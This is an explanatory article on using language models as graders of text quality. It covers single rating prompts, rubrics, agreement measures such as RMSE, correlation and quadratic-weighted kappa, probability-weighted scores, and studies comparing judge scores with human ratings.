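# Grading text quality with language models: single rating prompts and human-calibrated rubrics

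## What an LLM judge does and how its agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that someone has prompted to grade a text. The prompt contains the text, grading instructions and usually the task the writer was given, and the model replies with a score. Researchers and companies use LLM judges to grade essays, summaries, chatbot replies and other writing that has no answer key.

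The alternative is to ask people, which takes longer and costs more. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare 2,205 pairs of chatbot replies in seven languages on five criteria and write down their reasons. Each pair took 12 minutes on average, at an average wage of $25 an hour, so a pair cost $5 and the whole collection took about 440 hours and cost $11,000, with only one person's opinion on each pair. For comparison, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three commercial LLM judges on 5,003 items, each being one criterion applied to one text. A whole run cost roughly $2 with the cheapest judge and $20 with the most expensive. Evaluators therefore usually have a judge's score for each of thousands of texts but human ratings for only a small share, which they must use to work out how far to trust the judge on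 the rest.

The phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) note that it typically refers to language models that evaluate the output of other language models, but they extend it to any rating or labelling that people traditionally did, so it covers grading a student's essay as well as a chatbot's reply. A text's human label is the rating it gets from a human rater, or the average if there are several raters. Researchers compare the judge with this label, although an average hides disagreement among the raters.

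### Scoring one text or comparing two

A judge can score each text by itself or compare two texts and pick the better one. *SCAN* (2025) cites earlier work that found comparison more reliable, but rejects it because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. Scoring a thousand texts individually takes a thousand judgments, while comparing every pair takes 499,500.

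The reliability claim is also open to dispute. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested the effect of distractor features, which a judge favours although they add nothing to a text's quality. Preferences between two texts flipped in about 35% of cases, and absolute scores flipped in 9%. These figures measure resistance to manipulation, not agreement with people. Grading mostly calls for scores of single texts, because a comparison can put one essay above another without settling whether either deserves to pass. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists rubric-based grading and educational feedback among the uses for which such scores matter most. From here on, judging means scoring one text at a time.

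### Rubrics

A rubric is a set of criteria with descriptions of each level of performance. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) explains that educational assessment distinguishes holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgement, from analytic rubrics, which score each criterion separately. Holistic rubrics are faster to apply but less informative. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds atomic rubrics, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question.

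Here is a short analytic rubric, invented for illustration, for summaries of news articles. Scores of 2 and 4 are for cases in between.

| Criterion | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Two or more claims contradict the article | One claim contradicts the article | Every claim matches the article |
| Coverage | The main event is missing | The main event is there, its cause or outcome is missing | Event, cause and outcome are all there |
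| Clarity | A reader needs the article to follow the summary | One or two sentences need a second reading | Clear at first reading |

Rubric levels are hard to word precisely. The essay rubric in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a Korean study, gives 5 points when the evidence is appropriate, 3 when "at least one piece is inappropriate" and 1 when two or more pieces are. Taken literally, these definitions give an essay with two inappropriate pieces of evidence both a 3 and a 1. In one phase of the study, 47 of 1,440 criterion scores fell between the printed levels, and the rubric has no rule for interpreting them.

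### Three ways to put the question

A **single rating prompt** requests one overall score, with little or no description of what each score means. The prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) is typical. The judge must return a whole number from 0 to 100 without an explanation. The prompt has one line each on helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, but it doesn't describe how a 60 differs from a 70.

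A **one-call rubric** is a single request that contains a full scoring guide. This definition covers two quite different methods. In *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of chats in Brazilian Portuguese, the judge receives the whole checklist and answers yes or no to each item, and a formula turns the answers into a score. In WildBench, an earlier benchmark that *Prosa* contrasts with its own approach, the judge also receives a checklist but returns a single number from 1 to 10.

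**Per-criterion scoring** sends a separate request for each criterion, so the rubric above needs three requests per summary. The grading software in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) does this by default to reduce the halo effect, where an impression of one quality influences the scores for the others.

A judge's verdicts can change depending on whether it receives checklist items in separate requests or all together. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the two methods using the same judge and items. With the open model Qwen3-32B on medical conversations, 89% of the individual verdicts matched, but only 36% of the conversations received the same verdict on every item. Chance does not explain the gap, since repeated runs with different random seeds agreed at least 98% of the time. The experiment had no human labels, so it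 does not show which set of verdicts is closer to what people think. Mikhailov and colleagues compared twelve judges with human preferences. Separate requests made little difference on average when the judges returned only verdicts, but lowered agreement with people for every judge when they also had to write out reasons.

Studies that seem to conflict often compare different pairs of these methods. One researcher may find that a one-call rubric works better than a single rating prompt, and another may find that scoring each criterion separately works no better than a one-call rubric. Both findings can be true because they answer different questions. The result from Mikhailov and colleagues concerns only the second comparison, so it is not evidence that rubrics are useless.

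### Measuring agreement on six texts

Suppose people and a judge have graded the same six texts from 1 to 5. The numbers are made up and simple enough to check by hand. A raw score is the judge's score before any adjustment to match human ratings. Spread means standard deviation.

| Text | A | B | C | D | E | F | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 | 1.29 |
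| Raw score | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.50 |

The judge puts the texts in roughly the right order and uses two of the five available scores.

The **offset** is the judge's mean score minus the human mean. Here it is +0.5, so this judge is lenient on average. The offset doesn't measure errors on individual texts. Text A gets two points too many and text F one too few, and these errors partly cancel in the mean. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 marks, and a marker gives them 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12. The marker's mean and spread are exactly right even though the ranking is reversed.

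**Root-mean-square error (RMSE)** does detect the reversed marker. It is the square root of the average squared difference between score and label. For the six texts the differences are 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 and −1, so the squares add up to 7, their mean is 1.17 and the RMSE is 1.08. Squaring makes one two-point miss count as much as four one-point misses. RMSE doesn't distinguish between kinds of error, so leniency and a muddled order can produce the same figure. It is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A grader that gives every text a 3 has an RMSE of 1.29, so the judge's 1.08 is only a modest improvement.

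LLM judges can do worse than that baseline. On HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies with human ratings, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a constant guess matched the rounded human label 60.0% of the time, while their three LLM judges matched it between 39.2% and 54.6% of the time. On the six texts, the judge and a constant guess of 3 each have two exact matches.

**Pearson correlation**, written r, is the covariance of scores and labels divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. In the example, r is 0.77. Adding two points to every raw score, or halving every score, does not change r, so a judge that is consistently too strict can have a high r and still be far from the human scale. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, warns about this and adds that a high correlation does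 not guarantee agreement at a pass mark. With a pass mark of 3, the judge in the example passes all six texts, but two of them fail by the human labels.

**Rank correlation** compares only the order in which two graders place the texts. Spearman's version applies Pearson's formula to the ranks, with tied texts sharing an average rank, and gives 0.79 here. Kendall's version counts how many pairs of texts the two graders put in the same order and how many in opposite orders. Either suits a task such as drawing up a shortlist, where only the order matters. Both ignore the offset between the graders' scores, and both treat a small difference between two texts the same as a large one. Ties are also a problem with judges that use few distinct scores. This judge gives tied scores to 6 of the 15 pairs among the six texts.

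An LLM judge's average mark can be close to the human average even when the judge ranks the essays very differently from people, so comparing averages alone can be misleading. When Yeadon and colleagues put sample essays with their marks into the prompt, the average LLM mark for physics essays moved close to the human average, but rank agreement over 55 scripts stayed near zero.

**Quadratic-weighted kappa (QWK)** tries to cover everything in one number. It is the commonest measure in studies of essay scoring by language models, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025). Its formula compares the mean squared difference between scores and labels with the one that random pairing of those same scores and labels would produce:

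QWK = 1 − (observed squared difference ÷ squared difference under random pairing)

For the six texts this is 1 − 1.17/2.17, or 0.46. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0; the constant 3 scores exactly 0. de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, write out an equivalent form which, with variances that divide by the number of texts, reads

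QWK = 2 × covariance ÷ (human variance + judge variance + offset²)

A difference between the raters' mean scores enlarges the denominator, and a difference in spread also pulls QWK below r. For positively correlated scores, QWK therefore never exceeds r. This judge's leniency and narrow range account for the gap between its r of 0.77 and its QWK of 0.46. De Raadt and colleagues found that QWK and the correlation coefficients mostly led to the same conclusion in the data they examined. They also show that such coefficients stay close together when the raters' means and variances are similar, but we can't assume that similarity with an LLM judge.

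QWK also has limitations. A low value can come from a difference in offset, spread or order, and QWK does not show which. It treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) notes that some critics think this assumption is wrong for human ratings. QWK also depends on how varied the texts are. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena show this with three essays in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*. If one rater gives 1, 2, 3 and the other gives 2, 1, 3, QWK is 0.50. If both raters instead give the last essay a 4, QWK rises to just under 0.79, although their disagreements are unchanged. A common rule in automated essay scoring accepts a system at 0.70, so the score of the one essay on which the raters agree would determine whether the system passes.

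### A floor under the error

Correlation and error are linked in one direction. Write h for the human labels, j for the judge's scores and SD for spread. Then

mean squared error ≥ Var(h) × (1 − r²)

The proof takes two lines:

mean squared error = offset² + Var(j − h) ≥ Var(j − h)

Var(j − h) = (SD(j) − r·SD(h))² + Var(h)(1 − r²) ≥ Var(h)(1 − r²)

For the six texts the human variance is 1.67 and r² is 0.6, so the mean squared error cannot fall below 0.67, nor the RMSE below 0.82. The judge's actual RMSE is well above that, at 1.08. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) proves that mean squared error is exactly the sum of three terms: the squared offset, the squared difference between the two graders' spreads, and a term that vanishes only when the correlation is perfect or one grader gives every text the same score. Here the terms are 0.25, 0.63 and 0.29, so more than half of the judge's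 squared error comes from keeping its scores too close to the middle of the scale.

Shifting all the scores or multiplying them by a constant leaves r² unchanged, so neither can bring RMSE below the floor. The best straight-line fit to the human labels reaches it exactly. The floor equals √(1 − r²) times the RMSE of always answering with the human mean. That factor is 0.44 at r = 0.9, 0.71 at r = 0.7, and 0.87 at r = 0.5. Even after the best shift and rescaling, the RMSE of a judge that correlates with people at 0.5 can be only 13% lower than that of a grader that gives every text the human mean.

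A high r, however, does not guarantee a small error. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts, which can distinguish between cases as well as possible and still be miscalibrated.

### Two senses of calibration

**Calibration to human ratings** means using texts that people have already graded to fit a function that predicts human labels from the judge's raw scores. It can correct scores that are consistently too high or too low, or spread out scores that are too close together.

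**Probability calibration** means that outcomes assigned probability p happen a fraction p of the time. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) defines f(p) as the average outcome among all cases with prediction p, and calibration is perfect when f(p) = p for every prediction p. If a calibrated judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to "raters will find this summary accurate" for each of a hundred summaries, raters should find about eighty of them accurate. The property does not apply to a bare rating of 4, which is not a probability. Calibration also does not prove that a judge is useful, because a judge that assigns every text the overall pass rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell good texts from bad ones.

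A model can give well-calibrated probabilities on one task and still need its scores corrected to match human ratings on another. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over permitted answers and writes no text. Its probabilities were well calibrated on their two sets of yes-or-no criteria, but on six of the seven sets with graded levels it scored texts lower, on average, than the human raters did. *Autorubric* uses "calibration" in a third sense. Its "few-shot calibration" means placing a handful of already graded examples in the prompt, which involves neither a fitted function nor a probability.

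## How a single rating prompt turns a text into a number

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) print the full text of a single rating prompt in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge of a chatbot's reply, consider seven factors (including helpfulness, accuracy and creativity), and rate the reply with a whole number from 1 to 9. The model receives only these instructions, followed by the user's question and the chatbot's reply.

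### From prompt to probabilities

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A single digit is normally one token. Having read the prompt, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Where the score belongs, most of the probability usually falls on the digits of the scale. Suppose a judge grades a news summary from 1 to 5 and the probabilities are these:

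| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The 0.50 is the probability that the model writes a 3, not the probability that a human rater would give the summary a 3.

Software then needs a rule for getting one number out of these five. Taking the likeliest score gives 3. Sampling draws a score at random according to the probabilities, so the same summary gets a 3 in half of all runs, a 4 in three runs out of ten, and a 1 or a 5 in one run out of ten. Two runs give the same score only about a third of the time. A setting called temperature controls the drawing: at 1 the software uses the probabilities as they stand, and at 0 it always takes the likeliest token. The probability-weighted mean uses all five scores:

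1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.50 + 4 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.2

The mean can distinguish between texts that have the same most likely score. If a weaker summary gets probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.08 and 0.02 for scores 1 to 5, its most likely score is also 3, but its mean is 2.62. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) states as a theorem that two different distributions can share a single-number score and still have different means. The mean also loses information, because it is 3.0 both when all the probability is on 3 and when it is split evenly between 1 and 5.

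Tokens that are not scores also receive some probability, so the probabilities of the five digits can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, the weighted sum for the first summary is too low, at 2.88, unless the software divides it by 0.9. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) notes that a model writes a decimal such as 3.8 as three tokens, "3", "." and "8", so the probability of the first digit is a poor guide to the whole score. Using whole numbers that fit in one token avoids this problem.

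Wang, Zhang and Choi tested the rules on pairs of replies where people had preferred one. The judge got one point for picking that reply and half a point for a tie. The mean was more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered several judges and datasets and included prompts that showed the judge both replies at once. In one set of comparisons, the judge scored each reply separately, without writing an explanation first, and the reply with the higher score counted as its choice. There the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 such pairs, from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Ties account for most of the gap. Using the most likely score, GPT-4o tied 17% of the pairs and Llama tied 35%. On those tied pairs, the mean still picked the better reply about 70% of the time. The experiment shows that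 the mean orders texts better, but not that a mean of 3.2 is closer than a 3 to the rating people would give.

### What the prompt leaves open

That prompt doesn't weight its seven factors or describe any of its nine scores. An earlier template in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) describes only the two ends of a five-star scale. For example, five stars means "perfect" fluency and one star means the opposite, but two, three and four stars are left to the model's interpretation. Such a prompt also doesn't define quality, so the model can give higher scores to text that is merely longer or more polished.

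People would have the same trouble. Suppose two readers agree that a news summary deserves 5 for coverage and 5 for clarity, but only 2 for accuracy because it gets the date of the main event wrong. One reader averages the three scores and gives the summary a 4, while the other gives it a 2 because they think the worst fault should determine the rating. Neither has misread the summary or the instructions. Even if they weighed the parts in the same way, their ratings could differ because one might use 3 for an average summary and the other for a barely acceptable one.

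Expert graders do this too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam answer that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave 1 wrote that the answer omitted the decisive provision and earned minimal credit. The one who gave 7 noted the same omission but found the conclusion correct and the provision implicit in the reasoning. Three LLM judges, whose prompt did describe the levels of the scale, gave 5.5, 5.5 and 6.0. Those scores are close to the examiners' average of 5.3, although no examiner gave a mark between 1 and 7.

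### G-Eval

The best-known early attempt to improve on the bare request is G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, built on the OpenAI models of the time. It grades one quality at a time, such as the coherence of a summary, and works as follows:

1. A person writes a short description of the task and a definition of the quality.
2. The model turns these into a list of evaluation steps, such as reading the article, comparing the summary with it and assigning a score.
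3. The description, the definition, the steps, the article and the summary go into one prompt, which ends in a form with a blank after "Coherence:". The model fills in the blank.
4. The final score is the probability-weighted mean of the possible scores.

Liu and colleagues added the last step because they had noticed two problems. On some tasks one digit dominated, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, so scores hardly varied and correlated poorly with human ratings. The models also gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties.

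On SummEval, a set of news summaries that people rated for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings. Without the weighting it reached 0.502, and without the evaluation steps 0.500. Asking GPT-4 for a score from 1 to 5 on each quality, with no definitions or steps, gave 0.479, which is most of the agreement G-Eval reached. Weighting mattered more for the weaker GPT-3.5, where it raised the correlation from 0.346 to 0.401. For GPT-4, weighting lowered Kendall's rank correlation from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties in the unweighted scores, which their version of the measure counts neither for nor against the judge.

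Later the same year, Chiang and Lee (2023) found in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* that the automatic steps do not always help, and that a model does worse when it may answer only with a number than when it also explains its rating. Unlike the steps, which are the same for every summary, an explanation addresses the specific summary being rated.

### Changing the scale

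If a model scored each text consistently, changing the scale from 0–5 to 0–100 would just multiply its scores by 20. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having six models score the same items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Fractions were allowed on every scale, so only the range changed. The paper converted all scores to a common range and measured each model's agreement with itself across scales using an intraclass correlation, which, like QWK, reaches 1 only when the scores are identical. The average was 0.949 for ratings of how toxic a statement is and 0.740 for ratings of open-ended chatbot answers. On the chatbot answers, the models ranged from 0.868 for Llama-3.3-70B down to 0.479 for Mistral-7B. The temperature was 1, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the disagreement.

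Li and colleagues also had twelve graduate students rate 150 of the items on all three scales and compared the students' average with the six models' average.

| Scale | All 150 items | Summaries (25) | Chatbot answers (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.463 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.567 | 0.470 |

They recommend 0–5, which did best overall and on most of the six datasets. The evidence for using it to grade text quality is weaker than the first column suggests. Agreement on summaries and chatbot answers is far lower on every scale, the best scale differs between the two, and 25 items are too few to draw firm conclusions from gaps this size. It is safer to conclude that scores from different scales are not interchangeable and that anyone who picks a scale should test it on their own kind of text.

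Wang, Song and colleagues recommend finer scales to reduce ties. Their method asks for a score out of, for example, 100 instead of 5 and takes the weighted mean. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, it cut the share of pairs where separate scores conflicted with the same judge's direct comparison from 23.3% to 14.9%. They count equal scores as a conflict whenever the judge prefers one text in the comparison, so some of the gain comes from having fewer ties. But in tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, going from 9 to 99 points lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 81.7% with the likeliest score and from 88.0% to 86.7% with the mean. The likeliest score also produced slightly more ties, in 20% of pairs, presumably because the model gives a few numbers much more often than the rest.

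### Running the same prompt again

With the distribution in the worked example, three sampled runs all agree only 15% of the time. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on the same prompts. In the simplest task, the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its article. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. When the models rated summaries from 1 to 5, agreement between runs varied with the quality being rated and was especially low for fluency.

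A majority vote over the three runs matched the human labels better than a single run did. The figures are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Judge | One sampled run | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

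Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching sampling off hurts performance. Compared with one sampled run, the loss is at most 0.7 points, which is weak evidence because it is no larger than the usual variation between runs. However, switching sampling off also loses the 1.4 to 3.0 points gained from voting.

Consistent scores can still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 replies from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the replies, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, while the raters correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. The study is small, and the replies came from a very weak model, but the problem can arise with any judge. A judge that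 gives a particular score with probability 0.99 will give it three times in a row 97% of the time, whether or not human raters agree with it.

How much run-to-run variation matters depends on what the scores are for. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, repeated its judge's calls ten times on 200 items per task. The variation in the averages was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the gap between models next to each other in the ranking. A single student's essay is not averaged with other items, so the variation affects the mark directly.

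### Reasoning before the score

Many prompts ask the judge to explain itself before it gives a number. The explanation then becomes part of the text from which the model computes the score probabilities. *G-VEval* (2024), a method for grading image and video captions, writes this out:

p(score) = sum over all possible reasons of p(score given the reason) × p(reason)

Suppose a judge detects a factual error in half of its runs and gives a 2, but misses it in the other half and gives a 4. Its mean score is 3, but the probabilities after any one written explanation will show near-certainty about either a 2 or a 4, with no sign that another run could produce the other score. *G-VEval* reports that the expected score barely changed between explanations in its experiments, so a single explanation was enough there.

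Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o's score distribution on RewardBench was narrower when the model wrote a short explanation before scoring. The standard deviation averaged 0.31 points on the 1–9 scale with an explanation and 0.82 without one. Dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of the mean score from 72.7% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B but made little difference for GPT-4o.

Other results favour reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models that write out a reasoning trace before the verdict averaged 84.45 on a multilingual version of RewardBench, compared with 75.57 for models that do not. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation made most judges less consistent, though on hard cases a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. These findings are compatible with those of Wang, Zhang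 and Choi, who tried one short explanation prompt per setting on models from 2024 that were not built to reason at length, and found the most harm where scoring relied on the spread of the distribution. A model trained to reason can gain more from working through the text than it loses from a narrower distribution, and averaging over several reasoned runs recovers some of that spread.

### When the interface hides the probabilities

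Anyone who runs an open model can read the probability of every token. Users of commercial models can see only what the company's interface returns, which for reasoning models is often just the text. A reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, says the probabilities have been unavailable for reasoning models since the company's first, o1-preview. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread from spring 2026, quotes an error message that rejects requests for probabilities from reasoning models. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a report from January 2026, a user describes getting the probabilities with reasoning switched off but losing them again when the answer had to follow a fixed format. The three commercial LLM judges that Rao and Callison-Burch ran in September 2026 returned a verdict and an explanation without a probability.

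Without the probabilities, a 3 that was nearly certain looks the same as a 3 that was only slightly more likely than a 4. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) argues that a bare yes-or-no verdict likewise discards most of the information that could rank one text above another. Interfaces that return probabilities may include only the 20 most likely tokens, which is rarely a problem on a five-point scale. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which studies judges that also read images, had to substitute a tiny probability for missing scores in fewer than 0.5% of the Gemini outputs. Missing scores could matter more on a hundred-point scale.

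When a model's probabilities are unavailable, the usual substitute is to estimate them by repeated sampling. GPT-4 did not provide its probabilities in 2023, so Liu and colleagues ran each prompt 20 times at temperature 1 and used the share of runs that gave each score. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) uses the same method. The temperature has to be 1 because at 0 nearly all the runs would give the same score, which would not show how likely the other scores were. One of Rao and Callison-Burch's judges runs only at temperature 1, so its scores are not repeatable, but it is suitable for repeated sampling.

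Sampling gives a rougher estimate than reading the probabilities directly, and it takes more runs. The distribution in the worked example has a standard deviation of 0.87, so the average of 20 runs has a standard error of 0.87 ÷ √20, or about 0.19. If the true mean is 3.2, the average could easily fall anywhere between 2.8 and 3.6, and halving that range takes 80 runs. A score with a probability of 0.05 has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 runs. If the judge reasons before scoring, however, sampling has an advantage over reading the probabilities once, because each run produces a new explanation and the average reflects variation in both the explanations and the scores.

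## How raw model scores differ from human scores

Raw scores can be too high or too low, too close together or too spread out, and can put texts in the wrong order. Several judges can also be wrong about the same texts. Rao and Callison-Burch measured these errors on their 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, which come from seven public benchmarks. Their three LLM judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which are their makers' fast, cheaper models. Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return only probabilities, graded the same pairs. All five models were given the same criterion texts and no graded examples.

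The pairs form nine sets, two with yes-or-no criteria and seven with graded levels. In most of the graded sets, the human label is the raters' average rounded to the nearest level, with halves rounded up.

### Level

These are the three LLM judges' offsets on the graded sets, measured in levels. A negative offset means the judge was stricter than the raters.

| Set | Texts | Levels | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
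|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Essays by learners of English | 5 | −1.28 | −0.77 | −1.16 |
| FED-Dialogue | Whole chats | 3 | −0.55 | −0.35 | −0.52 |
| HelpSteer2 | Assistant replies | 5 | −0.48 | −0.26 | −0.39 |
| USR-PersonaChat | Replies in small talk | 3 | −0.27 | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| FED-Turn | Single turns of a chat | 3 | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 3–4 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
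| USR-Topical-Chat | Replies in chats about facts | 3 | +0.12 | 0.00 | +0.16 |

All three judges were stricter than people on six of the seven sets, and the gap was widest on ELLIPSE. Human labels were 4 or 5 for 36.3% of the pairs in that set, but no LLM judge gave those levels to more than 4.2%. Luna matched the label exactly on 14.1% of pairs, DeepSeek on 15.0% and Gemini on 29.8%, while two trained raters matched each other on 51.4%. Adding one level to every score raises the judges' exact agreement to between 46.8% and 59.6%, so most of their shortfall came from scoring consistently low. Rao and Callison-Burch chose that shift after seeing the labels, so the result helps explain the low agreement but doesn't test a correction. Rounding halves up also accounts for 0.23 levels of the ELLIPSE offset.

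LLM judges are stricter than people on some tasks and more lenient on others. On the yes-or-no criteria, Luna passed medical replies 13.8 percentage points less often than physicians did, but passed chemistry answers 2.2 points more often than teaching assistants did. GPT-5 was more lenient than people in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* by Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), where participants used chatbots to recreate a target image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-5 gave work made with GPT models an average of 3.85, while human raters gave it 3.52. For work made with Claude models, the averages were 3.56 from GPT-5 and 3.40 from human raters.

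The gap between model and human scores can differ between criteria on the same texts. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges gave summaries high scores for consistency with the source article, as experts did, but scored fluency much lower than the experts did.

The gap between raw model scores and human scores also depends heavily on the model. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Replacing the strictest model with the most lenient would raise the average mark by 219 points. Yet each model's correlation with the human marks fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation alone would therefore show little difference between the models, even though the choice of model could decide whether a student passes.

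### Why the judges were stricter

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that human raters follow conventions missing from the criterion text, while LLM judges apply the text as written. The ELLIPSE grammar criterion shows how this could happen. Its levels differ mainly in how many errors an essay contains ("throughout", "many", "some", "minimal" or "few or no"), but it doesn't specify how many count as "some". Raters trained on essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12 know how many errors are usual for such writers. A judge has only the criterion, which describes the top level as "native-like facility", and an average learner's essay looks poor compared with native writing. The judges matched the grammar label on only 1.6% to 19.0% of essays. On cohesion, where the levels include features a reader can look for, such as transitional words, they matched the label on 35.8% to 44.6%, close to the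 raters' 45.3%.

The two USR sets use the same criterion for how engaging a reply is, but human raters gave the top level in 59.4% of their ratings on PersonaChat and 34.7% on Topical-Chat, perhaps because they compared each reply with others in the same collection. The three LLM judges and Jev scored 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low on PersonaChat but at most 0.31 levels too low on Topical-Chat. The same instruction to score more generously would therefore have helped on PersonaChat and hurt on Topical-Chat.

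The judges' scores sometimes reflected the text better than the human raters' scores did. One LFQA answer stated that an SD card "doesn't require a power supply", which is false. Two of the three raters called the answer entirely accurate, and the third called it mostly accurate. All the judges rated it partially accurate, and Gemini identified the false claim. An evaluation that treats the human label as the truth counts the judges' scores as errors.

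Conventions can also make human raters stricter than model judges. Under one USR criterion, raters judge whether a reply is understandable, regardless of whether it is "otherwise well-formed". Two of three human raters failed the reply "i do n't watch it but i do n't really watch it", presumably because it contradicts itself, while every model judge passed it.

The hypothesis is plausible but untested. Rao and Callison-Burch inferred the conventions from the judges' errors and did not experiment with rewording the criteria or supplying example essays. On ELLIPSE, at least 96.9% of each LLM judge's errors were too low. Random noise in the labels would push errors both ways, so it cannot explain this result. A shared tendency to avoid top levels could explain it, and so could patterns that the models learned from similar training data.

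The Decider's result is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. With the same ELLIPSE criteria and no examples, it matched 51.0% of the labels in one of its two scoring modes, almost as many as a human rater. Its published list of training sources includes HelpSteer2's labels but doesn't name ELLIPSE. If the raters' standard is missing from the text of the criteria, it's unclear how the Decider matched so many of their labels.

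There is some evidence that a judge model can encode relevant information that its score leaves out. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* found negative agreement between the judges' fluency scores and the experts' scores. But probes, which are simple predictors fitted to a model's internal activations, reached an agreement of 0.42 to 0.60 for fluency, where 1 is perfect. This fits the idea that the judges lack the raters' scoring convention, since fitting a probe to human ratings can align its predictions with what the raters meant by fluency.

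### Spread

Language model judges often give good and bad texts similar scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had twelve judges score pairs of replies from which GPT-4 had already picked the better one. On a scale of 1 to 10, the preferred reply nearly always scored high, often above 8, and the other scored only slightly lower. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B scored the preferred reply higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both replies the same score in 42.5%. Because the preferences came from GPT-4, these figures don't measure how well the scores match human opinion.

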